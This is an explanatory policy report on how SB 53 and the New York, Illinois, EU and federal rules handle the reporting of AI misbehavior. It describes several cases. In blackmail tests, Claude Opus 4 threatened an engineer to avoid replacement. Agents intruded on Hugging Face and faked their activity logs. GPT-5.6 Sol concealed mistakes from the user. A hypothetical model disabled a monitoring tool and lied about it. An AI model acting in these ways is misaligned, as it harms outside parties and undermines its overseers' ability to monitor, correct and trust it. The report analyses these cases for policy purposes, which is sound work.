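- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
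- evading the control of its developer or user

Autonomous crime and escape from control are both forms of misbehavior, but few of the examples developers have published come close to the required scale. A fall in a company's share price does not count toward the $1 billion threshold. Critics cited by CalMatters (2025) objected that the definition leaves out disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage.

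### The framework and the transparency report

A large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must explain how the company approaches ten topics, including how it decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does about them and how it uses outside testers. The topic closest to misbehavior is the risk that a model in internal use gets around oversight. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

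A framework describes methods rather than results, so a company that catches a model deceiving its staff doesn't have to mention the incident in its framework. Results belong in the transparency report, which a developer must publish by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one.

A smaller frontier developer's short report needs only seven basic items, such as a way to contact the company and any general restrictions on using the model. Wiener told the Assembly committee that smaller developers would still have to disclose "basic high level safety details", according to CalMatters. But the seven items don't include test results or an account of risks, so a smaller developer whose model had attempted blackmail in every test could publish a complete report without mentioning it.

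A large developer must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework for that model. This requirement is the only part of SB 53 that can oblige a company to publish a finding of misbehavior, and whether it does depends heavily on the framework the company writes. If the framework calls for testing whether a model resists being shut down, the company must summarize the results, but if the company runs that test outside its framework, it can choose whether to publish them. A framework probably can't omit loss of control altogether, because the act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading control, but it can leave out any particular test.

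Two companies can therefore comply fully and disclose very different amounts. Anthropic's safety policy requires it to assess misalignment among other dangers, according to its system card for Claude Opus 4.8. A competitor with a narrower policy would have less to summarize.

The act also does not set a length or level of detail for the summaries. It encourages disclosures that match or exceed the industry's best practices, but expressly makes this optional.

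The report is tied to deployment, which leaves other gaps. Running a model inside the company does not count as deploying it, and neither does giving outsiders access mainly to evaluate it. A developer can therefore use a powerful model internally for months without publishing anything about it. If a problem comes to light after release, the developer has no clear duty to add it to the report. It must report again when it releases a new or substantially modified model, but its own framework describes how it decides which modifications are substantial.

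### Critical safety incidents

Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to Cal OES. There are four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or theft of or tampering with them, if this causes death or bodily injury
- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes
- loss of control of a frontier model, if this causes death or bodily injury
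- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring

Only the deception category can apply when nobody has been harmed. The model must deceive the developer, so lying to a customer does not count. The deception must also happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The act does not define that phrase or give a baseline for judging an increase.

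People often describe these rules inaccurately. They cover deception as well as incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, but KQED's July 2026 article *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* left out deception when it described what developers must report. The statute's exception for evaluations applies only to deception, though KQED and Mission Local wrote as though it applied to every kind of incident. A developer that lost control of a model during a safety test would still have to report it if the model injured someone.

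The duty to report incidents does not depend on a company's revenue, and a loss of control that injures one person is enough to trigger it. At the August hearing, however, Bauer-Kahan said that an incident would have to meet thresholds for computing power and spending, and then involve 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Jonathan Snow, the deputy director of Cal OES in charge of homeland security, did not correct her.

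A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, so it doesn't make any other kind of event reportable. Business groups had complained that a company might not know all the facts after 15 days. The act partly addresses this by requiring only a short, plain statement and letting the developer amend its report later.

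Members of the public can also report incidents through the same confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. It may pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, federal agencies or other state agencies. From January 2027 it must also produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, using only anonymized and aggregated information. Readers could therefore learn that developers had reported incidents without learning which developers had done so.

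### Internal-use summaries

A large developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it gives Cal OES in writing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) considered these summaries particularly important because the most serious risks may appear well before a company releases a model.

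This channel seems the best suited to misbehavior that happens while a company's own staff are using a model. But developers have to summarize their assessments, not list what went wrong. If a model deceives an engineer in March and the company decides that the incident has no bearing on catastrophic risk, it can probably leave the incident out of its next summary. The act also doesn't define "internal use". Writing software with a model clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether training or testing one does.

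The public is unlikely to see these summaries. They are exempt from California's public records law, Cal OES must restrict access to them even among its own staff, and its annual report need only cover critical safety incidents.

### False statements, redactions and penalties

SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Unlike the reporting duties, the ban applies to any statement, including a blog post or an interview.

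SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk doesn't require a developer to disclose anything. A company could violate the ban by writing "our tests found no sign that the model would resist its developer" after finding the opposite. Never mentioning the subject probably wouldn't violate it, unless the omission made another of the company's statements misleading. The ban also doesn't cover false claims about ordinary misbehavior, such as how often a model invents research results, unless they also concern catastrophic risk.

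Developers can redact what they publish only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. The act doesn't create a procedure for challenging a redaction or name anyone who may ask to see the full version, though the attorney general could presumably seek it in a lawsuit. These rules apply only to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the act. Senator Hawley complained that OpenAI had redacted its August report on the Hugging Face attack, but state officials considered that report to have been published voluntarily.

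Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides a critical safety incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under this part of it, although other laws might apply. In the invented example of two developers, such a developer's expected fine for not reporting would be zero.

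The state can also learn about misbehavior from employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let these employees raise such concerns anonymously inside the company, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. But an employee who knew only that the company had left an unflattering test out of a system card might have no violation to report.

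### The Claude Opus 4 blackmail finding

Anthropic published the blackmail result in May 2025, before SB 53 took its final form. A large developer that got the same result today with a model above the computing threshold would not have to report it as an incident, and might not have to publish it.

The result is not a critical safety incident, because nobody was harmed and the model mostly disclosed what it was doing. The exception for evaluations would probably have applied anyway.

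It is harder to say whether the developer must publish the blackmail result. A threat to reveal one engineer's affair is very far from the act's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, even though extortion is on its list of autonomous crimes. The stronger argument for publishing the result is that it is evidence of whether a model would evade its developer's control on a larger scale. If the developer's framework called for the test for that reason, the transparency report would have to summarize the assessment and its results.

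Even then, the developer might not have to give the figure of 84%. It could report, as Anthropic concluded, that its concerns did not amount to a major new risk, add a sentence saying the model had sometimes acted harmfully in extreme scenarios, and argue that this was an adequate summary. Anthropic's account of the emails, the forced choice and the rate went well beyond what SB 53 clearly requires. The confidential internal-use summary would probably mention the test only if the company had relied on it to assess the risk of using the model in-house.

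A smaller frontier developer could say nothing at all about the result.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish an account of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. State officials say OpenAI did not have to report the attack to them either, but the law's text is less clear on this than they have acknowledged.

The categories that require harm don't seem to apply. The act lists cyberattacks without human oversight, but no one has reported damage on the required scale. OpenAI had arguably lost control of its agents, but they injured nobody. John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, told the August hearing that he could not yet classify the incident legally. He said "loss of control" has both technical and legal meanings, and offered to follow up after the company's investigation.

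Snow said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold, and that the public had learned about the intrusions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta through voluntary disclosure. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

In their exchange about the threshold, neither Snow nor Bauer-Kahan mentioned the deception category, where OpenAI's duty to report is most debatable. Snow spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood Research published their findings. Mission Local reports that, according to METR, the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks very much like using deception to subvert a developer's monitoring.

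The exception for tests covers those designed to elicit "this behavior", which most naturally means deceiving the developer. The evaluation measured hacking ability, so if that reading is right, the exception doesn't excuse OpenAI from reporting that its agents also falsified their records. OpenAI might answer that a hacking test with the usual safeguards turned off is bound to invite attempts to get around controls.

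Finally, the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents had cooperated in attacking an outside company, which is some evidence of greater risk, but Lindsay stressed that the tests ran with reduced safeguards and did not represent how OpenAI normally deploys its models. The case for a confidential report seems reasonable but not conclusive. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the attack, but Mission Local does not say whether it concerns SB 53.

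The other reporting channels would have produced little information about the attack. One of the models was an unreleased prototype, so OpenAI had no transparency report to publish for it. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but SB 53 doesn't clearly require a developer to update a report because of a later incident. OpenAI may have had to cover the attack in a confidential internal-use summary if testing counts as internal use and the company assessed what the attack meant for catastrophic risk.

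SB 53 also lets developers choose whether to report incidents with models that aren't frontier models, whatever the harm. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, said at the hearing that one of the models involved in the company's intrusions was not a frontier model.

Neither Cal OES nor any developer appears to have said publicly that a 2026 incident was reported to the state under SB 53. Snow said that his agency had briefed developers on their reporting duties after the intrusions and had scheduled more meetings. When Bauer-Kahan later asked whether the portal had received any reports, he replied that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on sharing information, then discussed the threshold. Because the reports are confidential, a developer could have filed one without any public announcement. The first annual report may show whether Cal OES has reviewed any incident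 reports.

Bauer-Kahan told Snow that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful to the state than what it would get under SB 53. In July, Wiener told KQED that he still considered the law strong, but he later told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have covered the attack. In August, OpenAI itself called for California to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

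### Deception in ordinary internal use

Suppose an engineer at a large developer asks an unreleased frontier model to tidy up some code. Without being asked, the model turns off a tool that records its actions and tells the engineer that the tool is still running. The company discovers this a week later, and no one has been harmed.

The company would not have to publish the episode when it happened, but it is unclear whether it would have to report it to Cal OES. The model deceived its developer and interfered with monitoring, and did so outside any evaluation, so only the condition about catastrophic risk is in doubt. If the model had done this once on a minor task, the company could reasonably conclude that the condition was not met. That conclusion would be hard to defend if the model had done this repeatedly while it had access to the company's most sensitive systems. The act gives little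 guidance on cases between these two.

The company itself first decides whether an episode must be reported. If it decides the episode doesn't qualify, the state probably won't hear about it unless an employee speaks up. Many kinds of lie wouldn't qualify even if they were common. For example, a model that claims to have run tests it skipped has deceived its developer but hasn't necessarily subverted any controls or monitoring.

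OpenAI, for example, voluntarily reported that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes wrote itself instructions to conceal mistakes from the user. Under SB 53, OpenAI could plausibly have argued that hiding a mistake from a user is different from undermining the developer's oversight, and that the finding did not show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The state might still learn of the episode with the recording tool from an internal-use summary if the company considered the episode when assessing risk. If the company later released the model, it might also have to summarize that assessment in the transparency report. But it would not have to describe the episode itself unless an adequate summary of the results required it. This is unfortunate, because unprompted deception during real work can be better evidence of how a model normally behaves than deception in a test designed to provoke it.

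### How amendments narrowed the bill

Some of these gaps come from changes that the Legislature made late in the process. Wiener said that he had worked on them with interested groups and the governor's administration. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the technology industry's lobbying had weakened the bill. Besides dropping outside audits and cutting the maximum penalty to $1 million, the Legislature made these changes, according to the committee:

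- It limited certain categories of critical safety incident to events that actually result in harm.
- It removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosures and replaced them with confidential summaries to Cal OES.
- It gave smaller frontier developers a less demanding transparency report.
- It added the exception for false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

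For the intrusions of 2026, the limit on incident categories probably mattered more than the smaller penalty, because a higher maximum penalty would have made no difference to an event that a company did not have to report. However, the committee's list of changes doesn't include the earlier wording, so it doesn't show whether the original categories would have covered the Hugging Face attack. The whistleblower part of the enacted law still defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly, so theft of a model's weights can count there if it causes property damage, even if it injures nobody.

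Lawmakers had a plausible security reason to make the internal-use assessments confidential. The business groups warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain them, and wanted Cal OES to protect them carefully. But confidentiality also removed a way for the public to compare how developers handle unreleased models.

Some changes strengthened the bill. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final act lowered the threshold of 100 deaths to 50 deaths or serious injuries. This makes little difference for most published findings of misbehavior, which involve no deaths.

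### Could a developer comply by doing almost nothing?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has criticized SB 53, arguing that a developer could lawfully report that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk. The committee gave this criticism some support when it wrote that the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess and manage such risks, since that wording would allow a developer to answer that it does not.

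The criticism is right about a developer that does very little, but probably not about one that does nothing. Under the enacted text, a large developer must describe "how" it approaches each of the ten topics, and the act defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. If a developer wrote only "we do not assess these risks", the attorney general could argue that this was not a framework, because it contained no protocols. But a developer could write a weak protocol for each topic, and the act contains no standard for deciding when a protocol is too weak.

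The main reply, made in Anthropic's letter to the committee, is that developers would become publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks and face financial penalties for breaking them. Before SB 53, a company that promised to test its models for sabotage and then skipped the tests risked mainly its reputation. Now the attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. Publication also lets researchers, journalists and competitors compare frameworks and criticize poor ones.

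This makes existing promises more reliable, but it gives a company a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to a particular test before every release can break the law by missing one, so a vague commitment to "appropriate testing" leaves it much more room. SB 53 also allows a large developer to weaken its commitments, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification for the change. Critics can examine the justification, but the act doesn't let anyone reject it. KQED cites the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models came near certain danger levels.

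Public criticism is also more effective against a poor framework than against an unreported finding. Anyone can see if a company's framework lacks a plan for testing whether its models deceive their overseers. If the company ran such a test outside its framework and kept the result private, outsiders could not criticize the result because they would not know about it.

California may still ask for more detail as it implements the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice the state has yet to make. It also recommends ensuring that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One author, Cuéllar, helped lead the governor's working group and has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at Cal OES. The state's power to require more detail is limited because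 the act gives no agency express authority to write rules on what a framework or transparency report must contain. The attorney general could test the minimum requirements by suing over an inadequate document, but a detailed standard would probably have to come from the Legislature.

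## Do other laws and proposals require more?

New York, Illinois and the European Union have each adopted rules that go further than California's SB 53 in some respect. New York and Illinois require incident reports within 72 hours rather than 15 days, Illinois adds a yearly outside audit, and the EU covers more models and more kinds of harm. But the two states copied California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, so a developer that doesn't have to report an episode in California usually doesn't have to report it in New York or Illinois either.

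The table's New York entries follow the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and its Illinois entries follow the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315. The European entries cover the AI Act and its code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the act. They come mainly from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Article 101 of the act sets out the European penalty.

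| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration in 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Developers covered | Models above 10^26 operations; fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Models above 10^25 operations, or smaller ones that the EU's AI Office designates |
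| Incidents to report | Four kinds, involving injury, catastrophe or dangerous deception of the developer | Same four | Same four | Death or serious harm to people, property or the environment; disrupted infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches; rights violations |
| Recipient | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
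| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | Optional | Optional | Yearly audit of large developers | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

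### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the December text with one very close to SB 53. CSIS reports that lawmakers removed the original bill's requirement for outside evaluations and its protections for whistleblowers.

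The deadline is the most obvious difference from California's law. New York gives a developer 72 hours from the time it determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or from the time it learns enough to reasonably believe so. The act does not explain which moment counts when the two differ. Illinois uses only reasonable belief. (CSIS lists Illinois among the states with a 15-day deadline, but the act as passed sets 72 hours.)

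A reasonable-belief rule makes it harder for a company to postpone a report by postponing its conclusions. OpenAI waited to contact the Australian government in 2026 because it wanted to understand the facts first, and a rule like this would give it little time to do so before reporting a qualifying incident. But, as in California, the deadline never starts for a company that doesn't search its logs.

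New York also requires slightly more of the published framework. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten topics, while California and Illinois require it to describe how it "approaches" them. An attorney general might have some success using New York's wording to challenge a very vague framework.

The new office could matter more. It will specialize in frontier AI, large developers will fund it, and the act includes a section on rulemaking authority. No California agency has express power to set a standard for transparency reports. If the new office can set one, it could prevent two companies from complying fully while disclosing very different amounts. The act is not yet in force, so nobody knows how ambitious the office will be.

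The higher penalty for repeat violations, $3 million, probably won't change much. Anthropic's revenue had reached $65 billion a year by August 2026, and at that rate it takes in $3 million about every 24 minutes. As in California, the New York and Illinois penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident faces no fine under these acts.

### Audits in Illinois

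Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind and the first to require yearly independent audits. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper.

The audits begin on 1 January 2028, two years before the audits that California's Legislature planned and then dropped would have begun. Each large developer must hire an outside auditor with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents. It must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls.

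Auditing in Illinois addresses one of the main weaknesses of SB 53. Suppose a company's framework promises to test every new model for signs that it deceives its overseers. If the company skips the test, or leaves a bad result out of its summary, it breaks the law in California, but outsiders may never find out. An Illinois auditor could ask to see the test records. That makes it riskier to pass off an incomplete report as complete, which helps competitors that report bad results honestly.

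An audit helps much less when a report is truthful but leaves a lot out. The auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework and the rules on publication, not whether the framework was demanding enough. If a company never promised to test for deception, the auditor would not count the lack of a test as a failure. A strict audit could even give companies more reason to promise less.

The audit also covers only one section of the act, which deals with frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in another section, so auditors don't have to check directly whether developers reported every incident. They could still examine incident handling indirectly, because a developer must follow its framework, which must explain how it identifies and responds to these incidents.

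The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The state agency and the attorney general also receive a redacted copy, so they depend on the developer to redact fairly. The developer also chooses the auditor and could replace a strict one the next year. Companies have the same power over their financial auditors, and financial audits are still useful, though their standards are much more settled.

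Two smaller provisions in Illinois should help outsiders compare companies. The state requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. It will also publish a list of the large developers that have registered, and will be able to fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to register. The list should make it clearer which companies the law covers, which even legislators have been unsure about under SB 53.

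The three laws share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a "core regulatory template". A developer that operates in all three states therefore has to meet the strictest version of each duty, and a leading company seems unlikely to withdraw from Illinois to avoid an audit. Customers elsewhere will also be able to read the published audits. Together, the laws come fairly close to a common national minimum for large American developers.

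The minimum requirement for reporting misbehavior is low, though. Whether the Hugging Face attack had to be reported would have been just as unclear under New York's or Illinois's definition as under California's, and a 72-hour deadline applies only to events that meet the definition.

### The European Union

The EU's rules cover more incidents because the code of practice doesn't require 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage before a developer has to report. According to CSIS, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

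The attack on Hugging Face looks much more like a serious cybersecurity breach than like anything in the American definition. If the European rules covered it, OpenAI would have had five days to tell the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. They might not have covered it, because they apply to companies that market models in the EU, and one of the models in the attack was an unreleased prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, would have been harder to exclude.

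A developer that follows the code must also send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before it puts a model on the market. According to the law firm BCLP, this report describes how the company identified, analyzed and reduced systemic risks. Like the American laws, the code covers loss of control, but it also covers wider dangers such as large-scale manipulation. A test in which a model deceives or threatens people therefore fits more naturally in this report than in one required by a law concerned only with catastrophes.

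The report goes to a regulator, so a developer has less reason to leave things out of it than out of a system card. A frank account of a blackmail test produces no headlines if only the AI Office reads it. The office can also compare several companies' reports and ask why one describes so few problems. Customers and the public can't make that comparison, so a developer that also tells them about misbehavior still faces the candor penalty.

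The code expects developers to use outside evaluators, but they can skip this if their model is similar enough to one already considered safe, or if they cannot find suitable experts. Industry groups said this requirement went beyond the AI Act. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, said companies should not "grade their own homework".

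Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. The European Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. No major Chinese developer appears on the list, although the Commission warns that some signatures may take time to show up.

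Refusing to sign the code of practice does not exempt a company from the AI Act. Developers may show that they comply by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta must still evaluate its most capable models and report serious incidents, but it has not committed to the code's detailed methods and timetable. Two competitors can therefore meet the same legal duty with different kinds of evidence, which makes the European field somewhat less level than the list of duties suggests.

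Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls. The possible fines are also much larger than the American ones. A fine of 3% would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. In the invented example of two developers, a fine that large could outweigh the gain from staying silent even if the chance of being fined was small. By early October the Commission had held these powers for only two months, so it is still unclear how it will use them.

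### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53, published on 21 August 2026, surprised people partly because they remembered the company as an opponent of the bill. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025. Constantin (2026) also describes OpenAI as a former opponent in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and Chen writes that the company opposed the bill in 2024.

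Chen's date fits SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed. In August 2024 OpenAI sent Wiener a letter, *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), with "OPPOSE" in its subject line.

OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom is less direct. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed a parallel framework, such as the European code, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane did not name SB 53 or ask the governor to veto anything.

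This was still a very large request. By its own account, OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code and had already agreed to let CAISI, the federal testing center, evaluate its models. Its proposed rule would have let it satisfy California's law without doing anything new. Californians could have lost the public transparency report that SB 53 requires, because the European reports go to the AI Office and an agreement on government testing need not involve publishing anything.

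The letter therefore shows that OpenAI wanted a broad exception to state rules, not that it openly opposed SB 53. Its lobbyists may have gone further in private, which would make Quiroz-Gutierrez's description correct, but we can't tell from the letter. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) also appealed to fair competition, arguing that consistent federal guidelines would "level the playing field for start-ups". Anthropic used nearly the same phrase four weeks later to argue for SB 53, but its concern was competitors that disclosed less rather than small companies' costs, which had concerned OpenAI.

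OpenAI had already supported the Illinois bill, including its mandatory audits, before the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. The attack therefore can't fully explain the shift in OpenAI's position, though it probably explains what the company asked California for in August.

OpenAI wanted the state to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protections against models that get around a developer's internal security.

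Reporting deadlines don't solve the problem of developers not knowing what their models have done. Anthropic, for example, took until July to find its intrusion of April 2026. A duty to monitor would make it harder for developers to remain ignorant. It would also reduce the disadvantage of the company that searches hardest, because its competitors would have to search as well.

The proposal covers only attacks on outsiders, so a model that lied to its own developer would fall outside the monitoring duty unless the lie was part of such an attack. In the passage that Chen quotes, OpenAI asks for models to be monitored but does not say that developers must report what they find. Unless the Legislature also widened the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face and still have no clear duty to tell the state.

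Monitoring is expensive. OpenAI said its new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and had delayed research, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, warned that such costs could become a "moat" around established companies if the rule eventually applied to smaller ones, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. His concern is weaker if the rule covers only large developers, but a smaller company that trains a dangerous model may need monitoring just as much.

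California does not appear to have adopted the proposal by early October.

On 9 September OpenAI went further and called for mandatory national safety requirements, Rozen reported for Reuters. The company was concerned that AI could speed up its own development. It had already preferred national rules to state ones in 2025, so the larger change was its move from favoring voluntary agreements to favoring legal duties.

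### Bills in Congress

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and others introduced in late July 2026. It would require developers to report critical safety incidents to a new undersecretary of commerce for AI security, who would also oversee the writing of detailed rules. According to CFO Dive, the Commerce Department could suspend or restrict a model's development or deployment after finding in writing that the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk."

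None of the three state laws gives officials a comparable emergency power over a model. But the power to write rules may matter more for getting candid reports, because it could let the department specify what developers have to report and how. Much would depend on how Congress defined a critical safety incident. If Congress used the states' definition, the federal government would receive reports of the same rare events and miss most of the intrusions that prompted the calls for a law.

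The power to suspend a model could also make developers more reluctant to report misbehavior, because a frank report could lead to a halt as well as bad press. The attorneys general's demand that OpenAI stop its tests was a smaller example of this risk. Requiring a written finding of imminent danger limits the risk, since most reports of misbehavior would fall far short of that standard.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a related bill the same month. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system capable of catastrophic harm.

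Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said in September that he was working on a bill about "catastrophic risks" with John Thune, the majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The bill may have better prospects than most because Cruz chairs the committee that oversees the Commerce Department and Thune largely controls what reaches the Senate floor. But Rozen reported on 10 September that Thune had not said when it would be ready, and without a text, no one can compare its reporting duties with those in other laws and proposals.

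As of early October, Congress does not appear to have passed any of these bills, and the Cruz bill does not appear to have been published.

### Voluntary federal measures

After Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, spoke of an executive order under which advanced models would be released only after "they've been proven safe". But the order that President Trump issued in June, Executive Order 14409, created only a voluntary framework for giving the government access to models before release. CAISI also made testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CSIS.

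Early access lets government experts find problems themselves, which in one way is better than relying on a company's report. But it mainly covers models about to be released, whereas the 2026 intrusions happened during training and testing. It also doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to "self-police", and that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit noted that the accord is legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

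The accord brings in Meta, which had refused to sign the European code. It also extends the idea of outside auditing beyond Illinois before the Illinois audits begin. But a company that breaks its commitments faces no fine, and the reported commitments concern how companies govern themselves rather than what they tell the public. As the invented example showed, a promise like this is most useful alongside a law whose fines are too small to determine what a company does.

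### Developers outside the rules

The EU's threshold is lower than the American one, so it covers more models. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26 operations, Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, and around 15 between 10^25 and 10^26, according to CSIS. All of them would face the EU's strictest duties if their developers offered them there, but the 15 or so smaller models would fall outside all three state laws. These are outside estimates, and developers don't have to publish the figures, so the number of models above the American threshold may well be higher.

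Computing power is also an imperfect guide to danger. New York's lawmakers planned to cover cheaper models made by distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a larger one) if the computing cost at least $5 million, but they dropped the provision. CSIS thinks they probably had DeepSeek's R1 in mind. A pending Michigan bill would cover some cheaper models based on their developer's spending and would also require audits, but it is not close to passing.

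An early version of SB 53 would have required California's attorney general to report to the Legislature if smaller developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. Lawmakers would then have had to pass another law before the state could cover those developers. The Legislature dropped even this cautious provision. In the EU, the AI Office can designate a smaller model directly, which seems a better way to handle a developer that unexpectedly catches up with the leaders.

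New York's act applies to any sufficiently large model that operates even partly in the state, wherever its developer is based, so it could cover a Chinese company. But a state attorney general would struggle to inspect the company's records or collect a fine if it had no staff or assets in the country. Lehane wrote in 2025 that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit from rules that burdened their American competitors.

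He was probably right about enforcement, but that doesn't mean reporting duties put American companies at much of a disadvantage. At the House hearing in 2025, DeepSeek's lack of published safety policies counted against it, and members treated Anthropic's openness fairly kindly. Not disclosing faults is more likely to help a company with customers who choose a model mainly on price and never read a system card, since an American company's published faults may be the only ones they hear about.

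### What would federal preemption do?

Preemption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Trump administration has pursued it, or something close to it, since 2025. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended limiting federal AI funding for states with burdensome AI rules. An executive order in December created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override existing and future ones, according to CSIS. Congress had considered and dropped a ten-year freeze on state AI laws in 2025. New York and Illinois went ahead despite this pressure.

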